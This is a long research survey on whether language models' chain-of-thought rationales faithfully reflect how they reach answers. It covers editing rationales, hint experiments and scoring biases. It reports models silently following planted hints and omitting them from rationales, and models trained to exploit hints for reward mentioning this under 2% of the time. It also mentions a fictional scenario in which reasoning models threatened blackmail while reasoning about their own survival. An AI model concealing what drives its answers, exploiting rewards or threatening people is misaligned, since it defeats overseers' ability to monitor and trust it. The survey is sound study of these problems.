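- *Adding mistakes* replaces one sentence with a faulty version from another model, and the original model continues from there. When 24% became 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. (The original answer, 7.2%, was in fact slightly closer.)
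- *Paraphrasing* has another model, which doesn't receive the question, reword the beginning of the rationale. In a rationale about what light and sound have in common, "both forms of energy that travel in waves" became "both waves of energy". If the exact wording carried hidden information, accuracy should fall.
- *Filler text* replaces the whole rationale with dots, much as Wei and colleagues had done in 2022.

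Paraphrasing the rationale left accuracy almost unchanged. Filler dots did not raise accuracy on any set and slightly lowered it on some, although Brauer and colleagues have since found large models that benefit from filler. The table gives the results for the other two tests. Each score is roughly the chance that cutting or corrupting the rationale at a random point changes the answer.

| Questions | Score, early answering | Score, added mistakes | Accuracy without rationale (%) | Accuracy with rationale (%) |
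|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exams in 57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

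The model gave a different answer with a full rationale than without one on more than 60% of AQuA questions, but on less than 10% of questions in the three science sets. How often the answer changed had little to do with whether the rationale improved accuracy. On LogiQA, the rationale often changed the answer, but accuracy rose by only one point, so the rationales must have turned almost as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right.

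Lanham and colleagues studied the effect of model size with a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a rationale. They tested a series of models with up to 175 billion parameters. On seven of the eight question sets, the 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest one. On six of them, it also changed its answer more often than any smaller model, probably because the smaller models could hardly use a rationale. For a cleaner comparison, they tested the models on sums of 2 to 16 numbers. Larger models changed their answers less often on every kind of sum, and models of every size changed their answers less often on easier sums. The researchers concluded that larger, more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks.

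### How much of the score is accuracy

On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without a rationale. The two answers to a question can differ only if at least one is wrong, so they could differ on at most 4% + 4% = 8% of questions. This measure therefore could not have detected strong reliance on the rationales.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, made a related objection after repeating the size experiment on three families of open models, Llama 2, Flan and Pythia. In the Pythia family, which runs from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they found the same pattern, with answers changing most often at a middle size. But the smallest models favoured one letter, so they rarely changed their answers. A model that always answers A gives the same answer with and without a rationale, even if it has understood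 neither the question nor the rationale.

They corrected for this by shuffling the answer options, counting how often the model still picked the same letter, and dividing by that:

corrected score = (share of same answers with and without a rationale) / (share of same letters after shuffling)

After this correction, the smallest models no longer stood out as unfaithful. But the corrected score rose steadily with accuracy, which accounted for 74% of its variation, compared with 2.5% for the original score. Bentham and colleagues reject the idea that a more accurate model is automatically less faithful, and advise against using changes of answer as a measure of faithfulness.

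Part of that correlation comes from the correction itself. With four options, a model that always answers A scores 1/1 = 1, and one that guesses at random also scores 0.25/0.25 = 1. A model that is always right scores 1/0.25 = 4, because the right answer stays at the same letter in only a quarter of shuffles. The 74% is therefore a stronger argument against the corrected score than against the original, which still has the ceiling that ARC Easy illustrates.

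The replication also weakened the claim about a best size. The share of unchanged answers began to rise at about 1 billion parameters for Pythia and below 7 billion for Llama 2, so 13 billion is not a general turning point.

Lanham and colleagues had anticipated much of this. They suggested that a large model relies less on its rationale because it can already predict the answer confidently, so in their account accuracy causes the low score and doesn't distort it. They also wrote that no single test is conclusive and that they had no independent access to the model's real reasoning. The disagreement is mainly about whether to call the score a measure of faithfulness. Researchers still use the tests. In *CASE*, Wang and colleagues chose early answering and filler text as their main measures because Zaman and Srivastava had found them among the most reliable.

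### Structures that imply a single answer

After an edit to free text, it is often unclear what the answer ought to be. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues avoided this problem by having models fill in a structure from which a fixed rule computes the decision. The four tasks were:

- grading chemistry answers with a weighted list of true-or-false items,
- checking claims through yes-or-no sub-questions,
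- checking statements about a table by writing a database query,
- predicting a program's output by writing out the value of each variable step by step.

Researchers edited the structured rationale, left the question unchanged and asked the model for its decision again. If a grader had ticked an item worth two points, unticking it should lower the mark by two.

The study tested twelve models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, without sampling and with the thinking mode of the Qwen3 models switched off. One score was the share of cases in which the decision followed from the model's own structure. A stricter score also required the decision to follow from the edited structure. Averaged over the models, the stricter score was about 18 points lower for grading, 24 for claims, 7 for tables and 24 for programs. The small gap for tables is not reassuring, because the models' decisions often failed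 to match their own queries even before the edit.

The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the largest gap on programs. Its predicted output matched its own step-by-step values 74% of the time, but matched both the original and the edited values only 16% of the time. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the figures were 60% and 43%. On grading, the gap was much smaller for the strongest models, at 13 points for Qwen3-235B and 6 for Llama. Somov and colleagues explain that a model that is good at code can work out the output directly from the program, whereas working out a mark requires adding up the items. It was therefore reasonable for the model to ignore the edit on programs, since the program was still in its input and contradicted the edited values. The result shows that the model took a shortcut from the question to the answer and reached the right output.

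Instructions to follow the structure had mixed effects. When the prompt called the structure the ultimate truth, Qwen3-8B's strict score rose from 52% to 63% on grading but fell from 31% to 21% on claims. Edits that introduced an error changed the decision more reliably than edits that corrected one.

In another experiment, the model passed the structure to a program that computed the decision. The gap then fell below 3 points in most cases, and Somov and colleagues infer that much of the original gap arose because the model had difficulty applying the rule unaided. That may be true for long lists of weighted items. But with the program, the model only has to copy the edited structure, so the test no longer measures how the model itself gets from a structure to an answer.

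### Harder questions and injected errors

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, edited one step of a rationale, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. They used only questions the model had answered correctly in several steps. On GSM8K, they changed a number or an arithmetic operation. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, they inserted text such as a confident claim that a wrong option was right. The table gives the percentage of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, with the model's ordinary accuracy in brackets.

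| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | 3.9 (86.5) | 22.3 (74.8) | 40.9 (57.9) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12.4 (55.3) | 62.8 (40.8) | 65.5 (40.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7 billion | 5.1 (38.5) | 2.7 (52.4) | 16.8 (20.2) |

For Gemma and Llama, errors in the rationale spread to the answer more often on the sets where the model was less accurate. The sets also differed in the kind of edit, so Jia and Mu tested both kinds with Gemma on easy and hard arithmetic. Changed numbers led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, the easy set, and 64.5% on the multi-step arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard. For inserted text, the figures were 6.5% and 18.6%. In a regression over 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation, not of the total variation. MMLU gives the cleanest evidence, because all its subjects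 have the same format and received the same edits. Errors spread in 7.5% of cases for high-school psychology and 53.7% for global facts.

Errors a quarter of the way through a rationale spread 33.5% of the time, compared with 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through.

Jia and Mu call rationales on easy questions decorative, but their test doesn't support so strong a claim, because the model could still write all the remaining steps after the edit. If it ignored a false 23 − 20 = 4 and continued with 3 + 6 = 9, the answer may well have come from the new step. They tried to separate silent recoveries from explicit corrections with a judging model, but the share of silent recoveries among continuations that hadn't followed the error ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the wording of the judge's instructions. The labels for whether the error spread were much more stable. But in a random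 sample from BIG-Bench Hard, human annotators found that it spread in 24% of cases, against 44% for the automatic labels. They found 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K, so the order by difficulty held but the differences between benchmarks were smaller.

The reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, rarely followed an error. Jia and Mu suggest that reinforcement learning taught it to check its work. Another possible explanation is that the model had already settled on an answer in its thinking block, since they edited the solution it writes afterwards.

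*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes inserting hints into the thinking blocks of three reasoning models. Across 45,000 samples, the hints reliably changed the answers. When asked to explain the changes that followed the most extreme hints, the models left out the inserted text in over 90% of cases. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often reach the right answer even after an error in their thinking. The two findings are compatible because a model can check an arithmetic step against the question, but a hint that names an answer may give it nothing to check.

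### Counting only the questions answered correctly

Jia and Mu had a practical reason to keep only correctly answered questions, since a wrong answer after the edit is informative only if the answer was right before. But the questions a model gets right are not a random sample, and *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) works out how much this can shift a score.

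In this calculation, A no longer stands for the answer. Let A be 1 if the model's answer changes appropriately after an edit and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 if it answered the original question correctly. Writing E for an average, the score over all questions is E[A], and the score over correctly answered questions is E[AC] / E[C]. The difference is

E[AC] / E[C] − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A] · E[C]) / E[C] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

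The covariance, Cov(A, C), is positive if the two outcomes tend to occur together. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. On easy ones, the model is right 90% of the time and responds appropriately to an edit 70% of the time. On hard ones, both rates are 30%, and within each group the two outcomes are independent. The score over all questions is 50%. The average of AC is 0.5 × 0.63 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.36, and the model is right on 60% of questions, so the score over correct answers is 0.36 / 0.60 = 60%. Scoring only the correct answers raises the score by 10 points, although the model responds to edits in the same way.

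Pan and Pan measured the gap on arithmetic problems built from chains of integer operations. Each edit replaced one intermediate value, and a program computed the new correct answer. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 answered 51.5% of 1,000 original problems correctly. It responded appropriately to 50.7% of all edits and to 58.1% of edits to problems it had answered correctly, a gap of 7.4 points. Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, the first two within the margin of error. About 43% of GLM-5.3's gap was associated with the number of operations in a problem, and the rest is unexplained. Counting missing replies as failures widened the gaps somewhat.

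The formula is exact for any such experiment, but the 7.4 points may not carry over to edited rationales. Pan and Pan posed each edited problem as a separate question instead of inserting the edit into the model's own rationale, so A partly measures whether the model can solve a second, similar problem, which unsurprisingly correlates with solving the first. If an experiment measures whether a model follows an error in its rationale, the covariance could even be negative, because a model that can solve the question is better able to notice the error. Keeping only correct answers would then make the rationale seem to matter less than it does.

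They recommend scoring every question where possible, and otherwise reporting which questions were scored. In their review of 18 papers, some studies filter questions by correctness, and some keep only those on which the answer is the same with and without a rationale.

### Removing shared features from the network

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, applied that last filter. They edited the network's internal state and left the words of the rationale unchanged. To do this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents an internal state as a combination of a few active *features* out of many thousands. Researchers often interpret each feature as a concept.

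They ran each question through the model twice, once for an immediate answer and once with the rationale in the input, and recorded which features were active at the position where the model gives its answer. They then subtracted the features active in both runs from the state in the immediate run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They tested five models with up to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, LogiQA, OpenBookQA and ARC Easy.

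Removing the shared features lowered the probability of the answer almost as much as removing the same number of the most strongly active features. Removing random unshared features had almost no effect. On LogiQA, the shared features in one middle-to-late layer of Qwen3-8B accounted for 96% of the effect of removing every active feature, compared with 90% in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The effect was usually largest in the middle to late layers. In Llama 3.1, it differed by up to 0.3 in probability between neighbouring layers, so a result for a single layer can mislead. The amount of overlap between the two runs hardly predicted the size of the effect. In the case studies, some features with a large effect corresponded to nothing in the rationale.

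A large effect shows that the immediate answer depends on features that are also active after a rationale. Wang and colleagues interpret this as evidence of faithfulness, but a model that ignored its rationale and answered from the question both times could also score very well, because its internal state would be nearly the same in both runs. When an answer is the same with and without a rationale, Lanham and colleagues count this as a sign that the rationale made no difference, whereas Wang and colleagues include only questions that meet this condition. This difference may partly explain why larger models look less faithful in Lanham and colleagues' experiment and more faithful in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

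### Rationales that the model would hardly ever write

The story about the most common language in Paris raised a problem that affects all edits. The model might almost never write the edited rationale r′ itself, in which case the experiment measures p(a | q, r′) where p(r′ | q) is tiny. If the model would write r′ once in a billion attempts, its term adds at most a billionth to the marginal probability of any answer, so the model could respond to r′ in any way without visibly changing how it normally answers the question. The model also gets little practice with such text in training. Early answering has a similar problem, because a model rarely stops in the middle of its working to answer.

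Jia and Mu accept that their edits are unnatural, but argue that during a task models increasingly receive text they did not write, such as tool outputs, retrieved documents or another model's reasoning. Jia and Mu's test therefore fairly measures how models respond to errors from outside, but it is less clear whether it also shows how a model uses its own rationales.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, compared inserting sentences into a rationale with using sentences the model could plausibly have written at that point. They used fictional scenarios in which reasoning models sometimes threatened to expose private information. They inserted sentences that might discourage this, for example by expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns. These sentences were handwritten, taken from another model, or taken from the same model in a different context. For comparison,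 they used resampling, in which the model writes many possible next sentences at the same point and the researchers choose one with the intended meaning.

Sentences inserted from elsewhere had almost no effect on the final decision. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the threats. In the blackmail scenario, the text right after the insertion showed no response to 11% of resampled sentences, compared with 25–28% of the others. Models often ignored foreign sentences or quickly overrode them, so an unchanged answer after a handwritten edit may not show that the answer is independent of the rationale. However, an immediate change of plan was only slightly more common after resampled sentences, at 67% compared with 62–65%. The resampled and foreign sentences also matched only in approximate meaning, so differences in wording may explain part of the effect.

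The same idea can measure the importance of sentences that the model has already written. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) took 20 rationales that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote for ten competition problems, each of which it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it. From the second set, they counted only the continuations whose first sentence differed in meaning from the original. They measured the sentence's importance as the divergence between the two sets of final answers.

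In the toy table for the cafeteria problem, the answer is 9 with probability 0.98 after the first step of rationale B, 23 − 20. If the model writes one of the other two rationales instead, the probability is (0.0225 + 0.2250) / 0.70, or about 0.35, so the first step makes a large difference. The next step, 3 + 6 = 9, makes almost none, because the model nearly always writes it after the first.

Bogdan and colleagues compared this measure with early answering on the same rationales. When they forced an immediate answer after each sentence, calculations appeared most important. When they let the model finish, the most important sentences were plans and expressions of doubt, such as a decision to go back and check. Forced answers can understate a plan's importance because the plan gives the model nothing to answer with until it has been carried out. Resampling may assign little importance to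 an indispensable calculation if an earlier plan made it inevitable. Early answering therefore shows where the answer becomes available in the text, while resampling shows where the model could have gone another way.

When a sentence is resampled, the model may write the deleted idea again a few sentences later, and the answer then stays the same even though it depends on that idea. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared in the rest of the rationale, and counted the attempts. In the blackmail scenario, statements about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly affected the decision. Plans for the blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them affected the decision more. With ordinary resampling, all kinds of sentence had looked about equally important.

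## Does the question influence the answer in ways the rationale leaves out?

When researchers plant a hint in a question and the hint changes a model's answer, the rationale often leaves out the hint and gives other reasons for the new answer. Reasoning models mention such hints much more often than earlier models did, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Published figures for how often DeepSeek-R1 alone mentions them range from 39% to 95%.

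These experiments change q and let the model write a new rationale, whereas the edits in the last section changed r and kept q. They therefore also work on easy questions, which the model can answer without its rationale. A researcher who worked on *Inference-Time-Compute*, an early version of a study described below, gave this as a reason for testing with hints.

### Planted biases in 2023

Turpin and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, using tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's solved examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. The models then often picked that letter for the new question. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the rationales never mentioned the order of the options.

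### Hints and reasoning models

Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's rationales acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%. Further training on correct answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Young (2026) found in *Lie to Me* that rationales that left out the hint were longer than the others, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

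Ordinary models score even lower. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared three reasoning models with seven ordinary ones, all of which wrote a rationale before answering. They counted only questions on which a cue switched the model's answer to the cued option. The table gives the percentage of these questions on which a judge model decided that the rationale described the cue's effect. Repeating the text of the cue was not enough.

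| Cue | QwQ (Qwen) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D" | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A black square beside one option, as in the solved examples | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
| A long argument for one option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| A wrong answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Another cue was the user replying "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", and every model mentioned it close to 0% of the time. Chua and Evans suggest that training makes some influences more acceptable to mention than others, and a professor's opinion is a more respectable reason than a user's doubt. Asking ordinary models to include all relevant factors in their rationales made no significant difference.

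Chua and Evans attribute the gap to training. Developers have usually trained ordinary models with a reward model, a network that scores the whole output, including the rationale. DeepSeek-R1 learned mainly from rewards for correct answers, which ignore the rationale. To test how a reward model might score rationales, Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score pairs of outputs that gave the same answer to the same question, one acknowledging the cue and one not. Leaving out ties, it scored the output without the acknowledgement higher 63% to 71% of the time. This evidence is indirect, because GPT-4o was a stand-in for the real reward models. But it suggests that rewarding only the answer, though it can't directly improve a rationale, at least avoids penalising one that acknowledges the cue.

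A model can also learn the habit from another model's rationales. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on R1's rationales, and the resulting model acknowledged the professor 48% of the time, compared with nearly 0% for the original Llama.

### Newer models, and who decides what counts

Young ran a larger test in February and March 2026, on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights and between 7 and 685 billion parameters. Each of 498 questions came with hints pointing to a wrong option. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the rationales acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the cases where it had changed the answer. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had little effect on the rate. QwQ and OLMo 3.1, both with 32 billion parameters, had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

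DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young says the likely reasons are more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a judge that used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The last of these can matter a great deal. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 changed answers. A search for set phrases such as "the professor suggested" found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of them. Having a panel of three language models judge the cases the search had missed raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, judging every case, gave the 69.7% figure. The table compares the last two methods by kind of hint, in per cent.

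| Hint | Changed answers | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this option | 2,034 | 97.3 | 53.9 |
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6 | 35.5 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4 | 69.9 |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 80.6 | 77.7 |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 88.4 | 79.4 |

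On the professor hint, the panel and Claude agreed barely more often than they would by chance. In 883 cases only the search and panel found an acknowledgement, and in 2 cases only Claude did. The ranking of the twelve models also depended on the method. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the search and panel and seventh with Claude.

The dispute is mostly over rationales that mention the professor's suggestion of B but say the model also reached B through careful analysis of the chemistry. The phrase search counts these as acknowledgements. Claude doesn't, because they present the hint as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible and has no human labels to settle the matter. The stricter reading is better for this section's question because the test includes only answers that changed when the professor's suggestion was added. A rationale that credits independent analysis is therefore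 probably wrong about why the model chose B, even though it names the professor.

Young also searched the rationale and the final answer separately for keywords. On average, about 87.5% of rationales mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of final answers did. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they have recognised, but a keyword search can't establish that, and there is little reason to list sources in a short reply to a multiple-choice question. Still, users who see only a usually won't find the hint mentioned.

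### Which answers enter the count

All these rates exclude questions on which the hint had no effect. This is reasonable, because omitting an ineffective hint isn't a fault in a rationale. But the exclusion has side effects, much as scoring only correct answers does.

Some answers change by chance. Chua and Evans found that models switched answers 1–5% of the time without a cue and 10–30% of the time with one. Only some random switches land on the cued option, so chance probably explains few of the switches attributed to a strong cue. It could explain a noticeable share for a cue that switches only 10% of answers. An accurate rationale for a random switch would not mention the cue.

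The rates for different models are also calculated from different questions. In Young's data, hints changed 44.6% of Qwen3.5-27B's answers and 20.2% of MiniMax-M2.5's. If hints rarely change a model's answers, the changes are likely to be on questions where its answer was already uncertain, and its rationales there may not resemble its other rationales.

Young's hints all pointed to wrong answers, which is a more serious limit. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this holds more widely, tests with misleading hints overstate how often rationales disclose what influenced the answer. A hint that agrees with the model's own working can go unmentioned because there is no conflict to discuss.

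### Two routes from the hint to the answer

A low rate of acknowledgement doesn't reveal how the hint reached the answer. With q for the plain question, q* for the question with the hint and a for the hinted answer, the change in the marginal probability splits exactly into two parts:

p(a | q*) − p(a | q) = Σᵣ [p(r | q*) − p(r | q)] · p(a | q, r) + Σᵣ p(r | q*) · [p(a | q*, r) − p(a | q, r)]

The first sum is the effect of the hint on which rationales the model writes. The second is its further effect on the answer once the rationale is fixed. In the invented table from the section on screening off, the probability of the hinted answer rose from 0.10 to 0.90. Swapping in the rationale written with the hint accounts for 0.70 of this increase, and then adding the hint to the question accounts for the other 0.10.

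Using rationales that never mentioned the hint, Zaman and Srivastava measured both the hint's direct effect on the answer and its effect through the rationale, and found that the balance depended on the kind of hint. When metadata gave the answer outright, the direct effect generally dominated in the smaller models, which could copy the answer and write a plausible rationale beside it. When black squares marked the option, the effect through the rationale was usually larger. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the balance varied with the model and the questions. Part of the slant in rationales written under the hint came from lowering the probability of the other options.

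For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, Zaman and Srivastava found that the metadata hint's effect through the rationale was negative. When they combined the question without the hint and a rationale written with it, the hinted answer became less likely.

Macar and colleagues studied where in the rationale the bias enters. Using a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they found 40 exam questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made the model give the hinted wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they picked one rationale that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then put its first sentence, its first two, and so on, into a prompt without the hint, and let the model finish 100 times from each point.

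The share of answers matching the hint usually rose gradually, with no single decisive step, as Macar and colleagues gave the model without the hint more sentences from a rationale written with it. The model did not immediately identify a flaw and change course. They call this "nudged reasoning". Writing a rationale involves many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and the hint slightly biases each of them. The word "Wait", which often precedes a correction, was 30% less frequent in rationales written with the hint. Because they selected questions and rationales that showed the effect, the experiment shows how the bias builds up but not how common it is.

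A similar pattern appeared in a more practical setting, where Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview a job applicant. The résumé stayed the same, but the applicant's name suggested a white or black man or woman. Rationales for such decisions almost never mention gender or ethnicity. But the name changed how often the model made certain remarks, such as that a candidate was overqualified, and some of those remarks strongly affected the decision.

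### When the model already favours an answer

A hint is one thing that can tilt a rationale. Another is the answer the model would have given without one. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, took the direct answer distribution as a measure of the model's prior belief B, and wrote the factorisation as

p(r, a | q, B) = p(r | q, B) · p(a | q, r, B)

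For a given model, B adds no new information, because q already determines the direct distribution. It sorts questions by how confident the model is before it writes anything. Wan and colleagues tested three ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and had four stronger models vote on which option each rationale supported.

The first factor, p(r | q), varied with the model's belief. In the main example, Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, a confident model wrote shorter rationales that gave fewer reasons against the other options and more often supported the answer it already favoured. As the direct distribution leaned further towards a wrong answer, accuracy fell steadily, but the model kept following its rationales at a fairly stable rate. Most of the additional errors therefore came from p(r | q). This evidence is correlational, though. A confident model is often right, and a sound rationale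 for a question it finds easy would also be short and agree with the direct answer.

The second factor, p(a | q, r), had a better test, in which one model read a rationale that another had written. Each rationale was chosen because it contained enough information to answer the question and supported a different option from the reader's direct answer. The reader's belief could not have shaped the rationale, so it could affect the final answer only through p(a | q, r). Across two models and two sets of questions, the reader followed the rationale in 38–51% of cases when its own belief was strong, and in 57–83% when it was weak. Some of the rationales may have been wrong, in which case the reader was right to reject them. The reader may also have overridden the rationales more easily because it had not written them.

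### Using parts of the question that the rationale omits

The second route also operates without any hint or bias. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought*, read 50 rationales with their answers from each of six sets of questions, all written by the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. On arithmetic and everyday reasoning, at most one of the 50 answers in a set was correct after a wrong rationale. On two sets of logic problems, 7 and 17 of the 50 were.

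Luck could explain the 7 correct answers that followed wrong rationales, because 29 other wrong rationales in that set led to wrong answers. It is a poor explanation for the 17 in the true-or-false set, where only 6 wrong rationales led to wrong answers and guessing would have given a more even split.

In one example, the rationale did not use two statements from the question, that Gary is quiet and that round, quiet things are not blue, yet the answer was right. Li, Cao and colleagues used a gradient-based method to estimate how much each statement in the question contributed to the answer. In cases like this one, the statements missing from the rationale ranked near the top more often than on average, and the rationale contributed less than usual. They concluded that the model retrieves the missing information directly from the question as it answers.

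Gradient scores only estimate influence, so Li, Cao and colleagues also intervened on the prompt. They added the statements that had contributed most to a first answer as reminders, had the model write new rationales and took a weighted vote. Accuracy on the two logic sets was 63.0% and 95.0%, compared with 60.6% and 93.2% for ordinary self-consistency. These small gains fit the explanation. The shortcut does not harm the answer, but the written argument is weaker than the answer, so a reader who checked the argument would reject a correct answer.

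### Without planted hints

People don't normally tell a model what a Stanford professor thinks, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions in answers to plain questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is the Ajay River south of Salar de Arizaro?" and the same question with the names swapped, so that one answer must be yes and the other no.

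Asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning that the river is in the northern hemisphere and the salt flat is in Argentina. The same reasoning gives yes when the two places are swapped, but the model still answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one rationale for the swapped question, it claimed that "south of" means nothing for places on different continents.

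Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on questions of that kind. They flagged 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. These strict thresholds miss weaker leanings. But when the researchers generated more responses for the eight models with the lowest rates, about a quarter of the flagged pairs no longer qualified.

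The most common patterns belong to the first route. The models changed the facts, for instance by giving a different release date for the same film, or switched to another kind of argument, and the answer then followed from the rationale. Less often, the reasoning was the same for both questions and only the final yes or no was wrong, which looks like the second route.

The order of the names might instead affect which facts the model recalls, and the answer might then follow from those facts. In that case the rationale would be accurate, though the model would be inconsistent. Arcuschin and colleagues think this does not fully explain the model's leanings, because they are systematic and the model's internal states partly predict them before it starts writing. They say they have not established the direction of cause and effect.

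They also found models solving hard mathematics problems with an illogical leap that the rationale presented as proof. When they asked the same model about that step separately, it classified the step as illogical.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026), a newer search for unplanted cases, uses counterfactual experiments to test explanations of a model's behaviour. In a reasoning model, its pipeline found many rationales that made no false claim about the cause of a decision but left out important parts of it, so a reader could not have predicted what the model would do.

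### Must a rationale mention the hint?

The main reply, described earlier, is that such rationales are incomplete rather than unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava support it with tests on rationales that did not mention a hint. When they replaced the rationale with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 72% in one. In a second test, they trained the model to forget individual steps of the rationale. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, at least half the rationales they could test contained a step whose removal changed the model's direct answer.

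Those results show that the rationales affected the answers. But a slanted rationale would pass both tests, just as it passes the interventions described earlier.

In another experiment, Zaman and Srivastava sampled many rationales per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance with 16 rationales was close to 0.9 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 but stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. For the metadata and black-square hints, it hardly rose as k increased. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the rationales are incomplete rather than false.

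The 0.9 can arise even if most rationales leave out the hint. If each rationale independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. Users, who read a single rationale, would then miss the hint 87% of the time. The judge was also unreliable. In the researchers' own check, only 36% of the rationales it marked as mentioning a hint did so, and it identified only 31% of the rationales that did. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of rationales, the chance of at least one false mention among 16 is 28%.

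Apart from the few chance switches, the hints in these experiments decided the answer, so they were not minor influences that a rationale could reasonably leave out. The models also had room to mention them. The ordinary Gemini and Qwen models in *Inference-Time-Compute* wrote 10 to 15 sentences per rationale, and mentioning the hint would have taken one.

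## Can the answer be made to come from the rationale alone?

A developer can make the answer depend only on the rationale, in the literal sense, by deleting the question before the model answers or by passing the rationale to a program that computes the answer. Accuracy often drops only slightly, and on some tasks it rises. Looser methods leave the question in the input and train the model to rely on it less. With nearly all of these methods, however, a hint in the question can still change which rationale the model writes.

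### Deleting the question

Suppose the model writes r from q as usual and then answers with only r in its input. The probability of the pair becomes p(r | q) · p(a | r), which rules out any shortcut from the question to the answer. This restriction also rules out legitimate uses of the question, and rationales written by people often assume that the reader has the question.

In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) measured how much this matters by fine-tuning small models (220 million parameters each) to choose an answer from a rationale, with and without the question. The tasks were e-SNLI and two versions of CoS-E, the explanations that Rajani and colleagues collected for CommonsenseQA. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

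| Source of the rationale | Question in the input? | e-SNLI | CoS-E, three options | CoS-E, five options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Yes | 98.7 | 90.4 | 80.8 |
| People | No | 97.7 | 84.8 | 68.6 |
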